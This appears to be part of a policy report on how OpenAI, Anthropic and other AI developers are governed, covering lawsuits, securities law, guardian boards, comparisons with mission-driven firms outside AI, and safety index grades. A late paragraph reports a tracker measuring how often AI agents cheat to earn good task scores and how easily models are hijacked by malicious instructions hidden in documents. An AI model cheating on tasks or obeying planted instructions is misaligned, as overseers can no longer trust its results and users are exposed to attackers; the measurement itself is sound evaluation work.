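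Attorneys general are also imperfect enforcers, because they are elected politicians with many other duties and can relax the terms they negotiated. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote about mission guardians with Reiter, told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list on the stock market at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. The public could write letters about such a request but would have no vote on it.

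Attorneys general can still use other laws against any developer, whether or not it has a public purpose. The Associated Press reported on 1 June 2026, for example, that Florida was suing OpenAI and Altman over claims that they had marketed ChatGPT despite serious risks to users. Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to revoke a corporation's charter for abusing its powers, but such a drastic step is hard to imagine against a company worth over a trillion dollars.

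Delaware's benefit corporation statute gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the balancing duty. Some people claim that Nevada's attorney general does have power over benefit corporations, but this is unconfirmed. xAI gave up its benefit status in Nevada with a filing to the secretary of state, and no objection from the attorney general has come to light. This is weak evidence against the claim, since an attorney general could have the power to act against a benefit corporation that neglects its purpose without being able to stop it from giving up that status.

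### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit tested whether a founder and donor could enforce OpenAI's purpose, which the public can't do. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued it, Altman and Brockman in 2024. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, he claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, the duty to use gifts for the charitable purpose donors intended. He also claimed that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at his expense and that Microsoft had helped with the breach.

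Musk wanted the court to remove both men from the leadership, undo the company's restructuring and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). CBS News gives the sum as $150 billion.

American law mostly leaves attorneys general to supervise charitable gifts. A donor who sues normally has to show that the gift came with particular terms, so the promises OpenAI's founders had made to each other mattered a great deal in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The court received hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and notes, including Brockman's diaries. Musk testified that he had been a fool to provide free funding for a startup. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit company and tried to control it.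 In early 2018 he had proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

The court also heard from two legal scholars, Harvard's John Coates and New York University's Daniel Hemel. CBS News reports that both saw nothing wrong with the for-profit business OpenAI had set up with Microsoft as its partner, partly because it had created so much value for the nonprofit. That is a good answer to the accusation that somebody stole the charity's money, but a weaker one to the worry that the business no longer serves the charity's purpose, because a charity can become very rich from a business that harms the public.

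On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported it, adopted it and dismissed his claims.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He had withdrawn his first suit and filed again in August 2024, so he was too late to sue over harm from before August 2021 on the first claim or August 2022 on the second. The cutoff for the claim against Microsoft, which he added later, was November 2021. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known about the conduct in question as early as 2021.

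Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, but it isn't clear that he has filed. The International Business Times headline is about a different appeal, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

After the verdict, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that the company had been and would continue to be "faithful to that mission". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had without question enriched themselves "by stealing a charity". The jury's finding supports neither statement, because the case ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether its present structure serves its mission.

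The verdict doesn't prevent an attorney general from acting either. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a charitable trust case, far longer than Musk had. But the attorney general has already agreed, on conditions, not to oppose the restructuring, which would make a later challenge awkward.

The case also shows a problem with suing over mission drift. By the time the harm is obvious, it may be too late to challenge the early steps that led to it. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had little evidence of harm, because the nonprofit still managed everything. But time limits protect investors and staff, who need to know that a court won't undo an arrangement years after they committed themselves to it. Musk, a co-founder who had once tried to take over, was also in a much better position than most donors to see what was happening.

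### Shareholder votes and securities law

The AI Now Institute published Lévesque's comparison of AI developers on the day Anthropic listed. In *Coming Soon*, which announces the study, Lévesque (2026) expects public listings to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit. But she thinks they also give campaigners new ways to influence companies, through shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies.

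Founders can outvote activist shareholders. At Anthropic, the founders' majority covers shareholder proposals generally, according to The Standard, so a proposal for, say, a yearly public report on delayed models would fail without their support. Campaigners would face the same obstacle at Alphabet, where Google's founders hold a majority of the votes, and at Meta, where Zuckerberg does. They could still learn something from a lost vote. If founders with about half the votes opposed a proposal and it got 30% of the total, about 60% of the other votes were for it, and the board might find that embarrassing. Activism is also open to people who don't care about safety, and most investors who buy a stake to change a company want a higher share price.

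Securities law may be more useful because it punishes false statements. If a listed developer told investors that it tested every model for dangerous abilities, but internal messages showed that it had skipped the tests, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could seek a penalty. Investors could also sue for their losses if the share price fell when this became public. Their lawyers might obtain documents that nobody else outside the company could get.

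But the law protects people who buy shares, so a stranger harmed by the untested model would get nothing from the investors' suit. A company can also protect itself by promising less and warning more. Jarvis (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* that Anthropic's registration statement has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, which include "existential risks to humanity". An investor who read them would struggle to claim later that the company had hidden the danger.

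Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has already helped outsiders by disclosing on its cover who elects which directors and how much voting power the founders would receive. Before the filing, people had to piece this information together from charters and press reports.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, wants to use the same method on OpenAI. It has written to ask the SEC to make OpenAI disclose each governance risk and what it could cost investors. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to the coalition, think the SEC should pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions to it until the company discloses this information.

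The SEC may not be receptive, since it has proposed rules that would require less disclosure from the most valuable newly listed companies. It also doesn't judge whether a company's structure is good for the public, or even for investors. The coalition's approach is also risky because it presents the Foundation's power as a danger to shareholders, and investors who accept that description may ask OpenAI to weaken the Foundation.

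### Outside verification

A public benefit corporation's report on its own performance would be more credible if an independent expert had checked it. Delaware leaves this check optional, and critics of this corporate form want it to be compulsory, as it is in France.

The main objection to relying on a verifier is that nobody agrees on how to measure the benefit. Experts cited in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say Anthropic is largely free to choose its own measure. A verifier can't calculate whether a new model was good for humanity in the long term. It also has a reason to be lenient if the company pays it and can replace it.

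Verification should work better for narrow facts. An outsider with access to the records could establish which tests a developer ran before a release, what the results were, and whether the directors saw them. These facts wouldn't show that the directors had made the right decision, but they would give shareholders some of the evidence they need to sue over the balancing duty, and they would make a false statement to investors easier to prove.

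Somebody inside the company would still have to act on a bad report. At Anthropic, this would probably fall first to the board's safety and risk committee. The Standard reports that its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee could go further and halt the release.

### Separate boards or mixed boards

Critics of OpenAI want the Foundation and the company to have different directors. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Four of them would have to leave one of the two boards for most of the Foundation's directors to be independent of the company's board. The six independent directors could then remove a company director without overruling a decision they had made themselves as company directors.

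Fried objects that more independent directors can do more damage. He told Gioino that the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had achieved "the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman returned and the directors and researchers who cared most about safety left. Fried doesn't expect the present board to do anything drastic, but he thinks a structure has to work for decades, under directors who haven't been chosen yet. Separate boards would make another confrontation more likely. They would also make the Foundation's directors more dependent on executives for information, unless those directors had their own staff or sat in on the company's meetings.

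Battilana, Pache and Lemmel-Hay, who have studied hybrid organisations for 20 years, recommend almost the reverse in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They want people with social and commercial experience on the same board, so that it pays attention to both goals. They found that such boards often split into rival factions, but that a good chair can prevent this. They interpret OpenAI's crisis as a split of this kind.

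At IDEES, the French temporary-work agency, the chair, Pierre Choux, met directors individually between meetings and explained each side's views to the other. The board had dinner after its meetings, and senior managers came to present their strategic projects. At Adecco Insertion, another such agency, directors and managers regularly celebrated successes together. The three researchers also advise chairs to review social and commercial results at every meeting and to take directors to see the organisation's effects for themselves.

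An AI developer could easily copy some of these habits. Seeing safety results next to the sales figures at every meeting would make it harder for directors to forget about safety in a good quarter. But nobody outside the company could enforce such habits, and they depend heavily on the chair. Anthropic's chair is Daniela Amodei, the company's president, so the person best placed to mediate between the trust's directors and the founders is herself a founder. Taylor chairs both of OpenAI's boards. Directors who get on well with executives may also become reluctant to overrule them.

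The comparison with the work agencies also has limits. Their directors could see whether the mission was succeeding by meeting people who had found work through the agency. An AI developer's directors have no similar way to check whether they are preventing a disaster. A work agency also usually earns money by placing people in jobs, so its profit and mission conflict less often than profit and caution do at a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

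## How mission-driven companies outside AI have fared under commercial pressure

Some industries have combined profit with a public purpose long enough for researchers to compare organisations before and after they took commercial money. The best evidence comes from lenders to the poor and from American health care.

### Lenders, hospitals and benefit reports

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Charities started much of the industry, and many of them later borrowed from commercial investors or became companies. Critics feared that these lenders would drift towards richer customers, because a large loan costs little more to administer than a small one. If every loan costs $20 a year to administer, a lender must charge 20% interest on a $100 loan to cover that cost, but only 2% on a $1,000 loan.

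*Microfinance Meets the Market* (2009), by Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch, compared 346 lenders that together had nearly 18 million borrowers. The for-profit banks made much larger loans than the nonprofits, and a smaller share of their borrowers were women. Mission drift could explain this pattern, but the banks may also have served better-off customers from the start.

Later studies followed lenders over time. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010), which covered almost 400 lenders, found that the average loan had not grown across the industry. *From NGOs to Banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2017) found that average loans did grow at lenders that had changed from charities into shareholder-owned companies. A change of ownership seems to affect loan size more than the general commercial climate does.

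Average loan size is a crude measure of mission drift, though. Suppose a charity lends $100 to each of 1,000 poor people, then becomes a company and adds 200 shopkeepers who borrow $1,000 each. Its average loan rises from $100 to $250, but no poor borrower has lost anything. The shopkeepers' interest might help pay for the small loans.

The Mexican lender Compartamos shows how hard it can be to judge whether a company has drifted from its mission. It began as a charity in 1990, became a company in 2000 and listed on the stock market in 2007. It grew from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000 by the end of 2006, according to Richard Rosenberg's *CGAP Reflections on the Compartamos Initial Public Offering* (2007). But it charged them interest of about 86% a year, before tax, and its early investors made very large profits when it listed. Whether Compartamos drifted depends on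 whether its purpose was to reach poor people or to lend to them cheaply.

Hospital studies can measure the purpose more directly because they count deaths. *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (2002), by Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan, examined hospitals that changed ownership. In the first two years after hospitals became for-profit, patient deaths increased, staffing fell and profits rose markedly. The harm was smaller in later years. Hospitals that gave up for-profit status showed no similar decline in quality.

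Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) found no such harm in a larger study, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, which compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that didn't. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. Death rates did not worsen at the converted hospitals relative to the others, nor did the converted hospitals treat a smaller share of poor patients. But the study covered only older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Hospitals also often convert because they are short of money, so some might have closed if they had remained nonprofit, and no comparison with surviving hospitals can show what their patients would have lost.

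In *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (2019), Leemore Dafny studied Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers that became for-profit in 11 US states. Premiums rose after conversion where the insurer already had a large market share, and its rivals raised their prices too. Nonprofit insurers with the same market power had apparently not used it fully. Differences in market share may explain some of the disagreement about conversions. The study also gives one of the better reasons to expect ownership to matter at a very large AI developer, although a price is much easier to observe than a shortened safety test.

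The evidence on benefit corporations is thinner. For *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), J. Haskell Murray looked for the public reports that state law required from 100 benefit corporations, and found that fewer than a tenth had published one. Most benefit corporations at the time were small private companies, and the law gave them little reason to comply. The result shows that a duty to report has little effect if nobody checks, though it doesn't prove that the companies neglected their purpose. Researchers can't easily repeat this study for Delaware companies, which have to report only to shareholders.

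### Etsy and Danone

None of these studies shows how investors get what they want from a particular company. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, is a useful case because its purpose had almost no legal protection. When it listed on Nasdaq in 2015, it held B Corp certification, which a private organization grants, but it was legally an ordinary Delaware corporation with one vote per share.

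By the spring of 2017 Etsy's shares were well below their offer price. The investment firm black-and-white Capital, which held about 2% of the company, publicly demanded that Etsy cut costs and review its options. In May the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and within two months Etsy had announced it would cut more than a fifth of its staff.

B Lab required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to keep its certification. At the time, this would have needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding shares, and Etsy gave up the certification instead. In 2018 it raised its commission from 3.5% to 5%. The site grew quickly under the new management, so many sellers paid more per sale but found more buyers. If Etsy's purpose was to help people make a living from crafts, the investors may have served it better than the managers they removed, though Etsy's former staff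 would probably disagree.

Becoming a public benefit corporation earlier would not have helped Dickerson much, because shareholders would still have elected the board. Danone's experience in France suggests the same. In June 2020, its shareholders voted by more than 99% for the company to become a *société à mission*. Emmanuel Faber, its chair and chief executive, told them that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist most associated with shareholder primacy.

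Danone's shares lost about a quarter of their value that year, while those of its rival Nestlé barely moved. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, campaigned for new leadership. The board removed Faber in March 2021, less than nine months after the company adopted its legal mission.

Danone kept its mission and its legal status after Faber left. Shareholders had approved the mission but kept their power over the chief executive, and the committee that monitors the mission had no say in his dismissal. His critics complained mainly about weak sales and too much power in one person's hands, problems that a company with a mission can also have. Faber himself had announced up to 2,000 job cuts a few months before his dismissal. The case is therefore good evidence that a purpose clause doesn't protect a chief executive, but it does little to show that investors made Danone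 abandon its purpose.

### Listed benefit corporations without a crisis

Several American public benefit corporations have been publicly traded for years without a public fight over their purpose. Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, converted in 2021 with the support of about 99% of the votes cast. Its public benefit is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs, so its ordinary sales serve most of this purpose.

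Warby Parker, which sells glasses, gives away a pair for every pair it sells. The company knows roughly how much each donated pair costs and can include that in the price. The insurer Lemonade donates part of its customers' unclaimed premiums to charities they choose. In 2021 it gave about $2.3 million, or 1.8% of its $128 million revenue, and lost $241 million. Investors unhappy with that loss had much larger expenses to object to than the donations.

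Both companies' shares had lost most of their peak value by the end of 2022, and both kept their status and their giving programmes. This is some evidence of resilience, because falling share prices brought activists to Etsy and Danone. But none of the three companies has had to withdraw its main product to protect third parties. Veeva and Warby Parker also had founders with extra votes when they adopted the status or listed, so their share structure may partly explain their stability.

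### Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's is a harder test because its parent company, the consumer-goods company Unilever, owned all the shares but could not choose most of the board. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream maker in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak. Unilever bought it in 2000 for a reported $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*.

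The condition was an independent board with 11 seats. Fried and Reiter explain that Unilever filled two seats and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could ask for one to be removed. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from using or licensing the Ben & Jerry's name in ways the board reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand.

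Unilever kept all other powers, including the power to appoint the chief executive, who ran the company's finances and operations and to whom all staff ultimately reported. The guardians could therefore object to decisions but had no staff to carry out their own.

For about twenty years, the Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by its account Unilever kept the factory open. The directors also considered suing Unilever at times. Judged only on the years before 2020, Ben & Jerry's would probably be the standard example of a guardian that works.

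The public conflict was about Israel, where an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in Israeli settlements in occupied territory. The Ben & Jerry's board wanted to end sales in the settlements, but Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger couldn't stop selling there and keep selling in Israel. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

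The chief executive also added a line to the announcement that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", against the wishes of the board, which was meant to guard the company's mission but had no staff. The board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

More than 30 US states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by permanently giving him the business in Israel and the settlements, along with the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name.

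The board sued Unilever in turn and won some concessions in a settlement that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would select with its consent. It later agreed to spend another $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The commitments nominally totaled at least $25 million, but Unilever soon rejected the groups Mittal chose. An arbitrator ruled that its first refusal was reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement and blocked Ben & Jerry's from speaking about Gaza.

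When Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025, a nine-year limit on independent directors' service was added to Ben & Jerry's bylaws. The limit counted years already served, so Mittal and two colleagues became ineligible at once. The remaining independent directors resigned when Magnum required them to sign its code of conduct. Within weeks only the owner's two appointees were left, although nobody had removed a director under the procedure in the 2000 agreement.

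Months earlier, Van den Hoek (2025) had been more hopeful, finding in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that the independent board had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission far better than contractual promises did. That was a fair reading of the first 25 years, but the board's weak point turned out to be the bylaws, which set the terms on which its members could serve. Whether Magnum had the right to change them in this way is in dispute.

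The owner could also withhold money. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation had received about $5 million a year from the company, but lost this funding in June 2025 after Unilever accused the foundation's trustees of resisting an audit. In March 2026 the foundation won permission to join the board's lawsuit, as Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Harvey (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* that by July the foundation was warning that its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation.

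On 21 August a federal judge threw out major parts of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Several claims about corporate control and money survived. Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). Cohen called the appointments improper, and the company said they followed the merger agreement.

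The new directors have experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*), so they may prove independent in practice. But they joined after the owner had shown how it could remove their predecessors. In September Magnum also accused Mittal of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*), an allegation from one side of a continuing lawsuit.

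Ben & Jerry's still takes public positions on political issues. Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight, Ben & Jerry's Shows its New Social Activism* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who listed recent stands on immigration enforcement and voting rights, and a campaign called "Fudge Fascism". The list did not mention Israel or Gaza. Cohen says the company has shied away from criticising the Trump administration, which is hard to reconcile with a company post attacking the administration's position on postal voting. A fairer complaint might be that the owner now decides which controversial issues the company can speak about.

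In late October the founders were exploring a plan to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees shares, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale. Boursorama's *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération* quotes Cohen as saying that all he could do was try to increase public pressure on Magnum to sell. He and Greenfield gave up their votes in 2000 and have no legal way to force a sale.

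### Can a guardian do too much?

Fried and Reiter accept that mission guardians can give in to investors, as most critics expect, but argue that guardians may also pursue their own idea of the mission at great cost and with poor judgement. Investors can't dismiss them, and nobody can pay them for success because "benefiting society" is too open-ended to measure. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

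Fried and Reiter find trouble at both companies that have had guardians whom investors could not remove, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in Israeli settlements, but Avi Zinger, the company's Israeli licensee, got a permanent right to sell there. At OpenAI, four directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he got his job back that year and three of them lost their seats. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors who answered to people with money at risk. They predict that few companies will choose such guardians again without giving investors a way to remove them.

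Two companies are very little evidence, even if they are the only two that exist. Ben & Jerry's had its guardians for about 25 years, and OpenAI has combined guardians with investors for nearly eight. Together they had two crises in about 33 years. If crises happen at random and at a steady rate, the standard 95% range for that rate runs from about one every five years to one every 136 years. An investor could not tell from that range whether the risk is alarming or negligible.

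It is also uncertain how much the boycott dispute at Ben & Jerry's harmed Unilever's investors. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in July 2021, about 30 times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same month, and rising commodity prices had reduced its expected profit margins. Its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his departure in September 2022, after a failed attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK and the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz on the board. The dispute surely made Jope's position worse, but nobody has shown how much it contributed to his departure or to the fall in market value.

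Whether the directors defeated their own mission depends on what would have happened otherwise. If they had renewed Zinger's licence, he would have kept selling in the settlements. Their campaign was a setback in that it made his position more secure, but it also led to the promises about almonds and donations. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding, in which case the directors achieved their aim.

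Fried and Reiter also argue that the decision was outside the company's historical mission, which they say was about things like sustainable farming and philanthropy. Yet the mission statement in the company's articles, which they quote, also includes ending injustice in "local, national and international communities". It also describes the mission as nonpartisan, and a boycott connected with Israel fits that description poorly. Reasonable directors could have read the document either way. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper. In the disclosure, he doesn't identify the dispute or who hired him. This is no reason to dismiss the argument, but it is relevant when he describes one side's conduct.

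The interpretation of OpenAI's case is even more disputable. Investors came close to a disaster in 2023, but the company was worth far more within months. The argument that OpenAI became less safe rests largely on the later departures of Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, and some of the people who left might have gone anyway. The directors said they dismissed Altman for his lack of candour, so it isn't clear that they were trying to slow the technology down. Part of the failure was probably also due to their poor preparation, which is not an argument against strong guardians as such.

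The Ben & Jerry's case could equally support the opposite complaint, that its guardians had too little power. They could start a public fight but could not control the staff, the budget or the sale of the Israeli business. The fight might have been avoided if they had had enough power to get their way without one, or too little to start one. Their partial power made conflict likely once the two sides disagreed about something both considered important.

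Fried and Reiter's argument is strongest on how boards change over time. The directors who joined Ben & Jerry's board in 2000 had served quietly on its old one, and nobody then could have predicted a dispute over Israel two decades later. A board that appoints its own members can change completely while its powers stay the same. The same reasoning applies to founders with permanent voting control and to the power Fried and Reiter favour giving investors to remove guardians. Future investors may use that power for reasons its designers would have disliked.

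### What carries over to AI developers

Activist investors are a smaller danger to Anthropic than they were to Etsy. A 2% stake in Etsy was worth roughly $25 million in spring 2017, while a 2% stake in Anthropic was worth about $26 billion after its first day of trading. Even that stake could not outvote the founders. But Etsy and Danone were not asking investors for much new money, so their shareholders had to act through votes and public campaigns. An AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power also has to satisfy investors who can refuse to provide the money.

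The dispute over the Ben & Jerry's Foundation is a more direct warning, because an owner could stop funding the foundation without winning a vote. OpenAI's Foundation is better protected against this, since it owns stock worth well over $100 billion. Anthropic's trust has no such wealth, and Fried and Reiter understand that the company gives it a modest sum for its expenses. If the trust wanted an independent assessment of a dangerous model, it might have to ask Anthropic for the money.

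The hospital studies matter for AI because patients, like the public, can't easily see when an organisation lowers its standards. But doctors can see what happens inside hospitals, and patient deaths eventually appear in public statistics. An AI developer that skipped a safety test might cause no visible harm for years, and researchers could hardly compare disaster rates across hundreds of developers. Any damage would also fall partly on people who weren't the developer's customers, whereas a bad hospital or ice cream company mostly harms its own.

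This difference also affects how much caution is too much. If a guardian delays ten AI models at a cost of $1 billion each, and nine of the delays prove unnecessary, investors will have good reason to complain about losing $10 billion. The guardian is still worth having if the tenth delay prevents $20 billion of harm to the public. Mistaken caution at an ice cream company is rarely offset by such a large benefit, so a guardian who would be a nuisance there might be acceptable at an AI developer. But this reasoning assumes that the tenth delay prevents the harm. If the researchers leave for a rival and release the model there, investors lose the money and the public is no safer.

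## Whether the structure has changed what AI developers do

A developer with a mission guardian may act responsibly for reasons unrelated to the guardian. The structure matters if it leads the company to accept a cost that a similar company with an ordinary structure would refuse. Publishing a safety policy costs little, so it is weak evidence either way. Giving up $1 billion of sales to test a model for longer is better evidence, but only if a company such as Meta would have released the model after seeing the same test results. Even then, the decision might reflect cautious founders rather than the guardian or the duty to balance profit with purpose.

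### Comparing the developers

Lévesque compared the business structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies did. OpenAI has changed its structure more than once, so it can also be compared with its own past. She found that structure alone doesn't make developers live up to their missions, and that structures meant to balance commerce with wider responsibilities can't withstand financial pressure.

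Her explanation is that AI developers constantly need money. She cites Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic lost less than $4 on every $100 of sales, so customers were paying for nearly all of its current operations. Its dependence on investors comes more from the computing power it has promised to buy.

A single expensive decision against a company's financial interest would refute her wider claim that companies always follow that interest in the end. Google is also hard to compare with the other two companies, because it can fund AI from its advertising profits and has less need to please new investors.

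The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using mostly public policies, research and company disclosures. The institute also sent out a survey, which five of the nine completed. xAI did not. These are the grades for the five American developers:

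| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The two companies with guardians came first and second. But five companies make ten possible pairs, so these two would take the top two places one time in ten even if guardians had no effect.

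The differences among ordinary companies are also large. On a plain average of the six grades, OpenAI gets 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.95 and Meta 1.05. The gap between Google and Meta is six times the gap between OpenAI and Google. Google and Meta are both ordinary corporations whose founders control the votes, so something other than legal form must explain most of the gap between them.

The governance grade may also count the structure itself. For the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2026) compiled an indicator called "Company Structure and Mandate", which describes Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit. If the reviewers still use it, Anthropic gets credit for having a trust whether or not the trust has done anything. Without the governance grade, Anthropic's lead over Google on the plain average falls from 0.60 to 0.46, so most of the lead comes from other areas.

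The index mainly measures what companies publish and promise. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs. Other scorecards have the same limitation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), for example, marks a promise as unmet where it found no relevant evidence, so a company that did the work without disclosing it would lose points. Good paperwork can also make a company look better than it is. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, notes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper.

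OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, OpenAI scored 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. A year later, OpenAI's score had risen by 0.18 and Google's by 0.25. The 0.07 difference between these gains is too small to show whether weaker nonprofit control made OpenAI less careful, especially since the institute changed the indicators in between.

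Tests of the models have had mixed results. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat to get a good score on a task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's best models, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's newest models were the hardest to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page.

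Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but other testers should confirm any result favorable to OpenAI. Customers also want models that do the job they were given, so an ordinary company would have the same commercial reason to aim for a low cheating rate.

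### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Mukunda's Bloomberg column, published in Bulgarian as *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, describes the company and the US defence department as at war over this. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says the Pentagon banned Anthropic over disagreements on AI safety. Of the decisions that became public in 2026, Anthropic's refusal is probably the best candidate for one in which a company accepted a loss on principle.

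OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025 and works with the arms company Anduril on defending against drones, though this doesn't show that it would allow fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation with a guardian, so having that structure can't explain why only Anthropic ended up in such a dispute.

The trust had no known part in the decision. It can't approve or reject contracts, and the public defence of the company's limits came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The structure may still have helped by making it harder for investors to punish the board for losing a large customer, though no investor is known to have tried.

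The cost of the refusal is also hard to estimate. A contract the size of OpenAI's would equal about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A ban would cost far more if it led the Pentagon's many suppliers to stop using Claude. But the refusal may also have helped Anthropic recruit researchers and win customers abroad who distrust the American military. An ordinary company that relied on the same researchers and customers might have made the same choice.

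Anthropic's limits are narrower than the dispute might suggest. The index's reviewers criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", and several news organisations reported that the US government had used its technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes the company's reported link to a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab that killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

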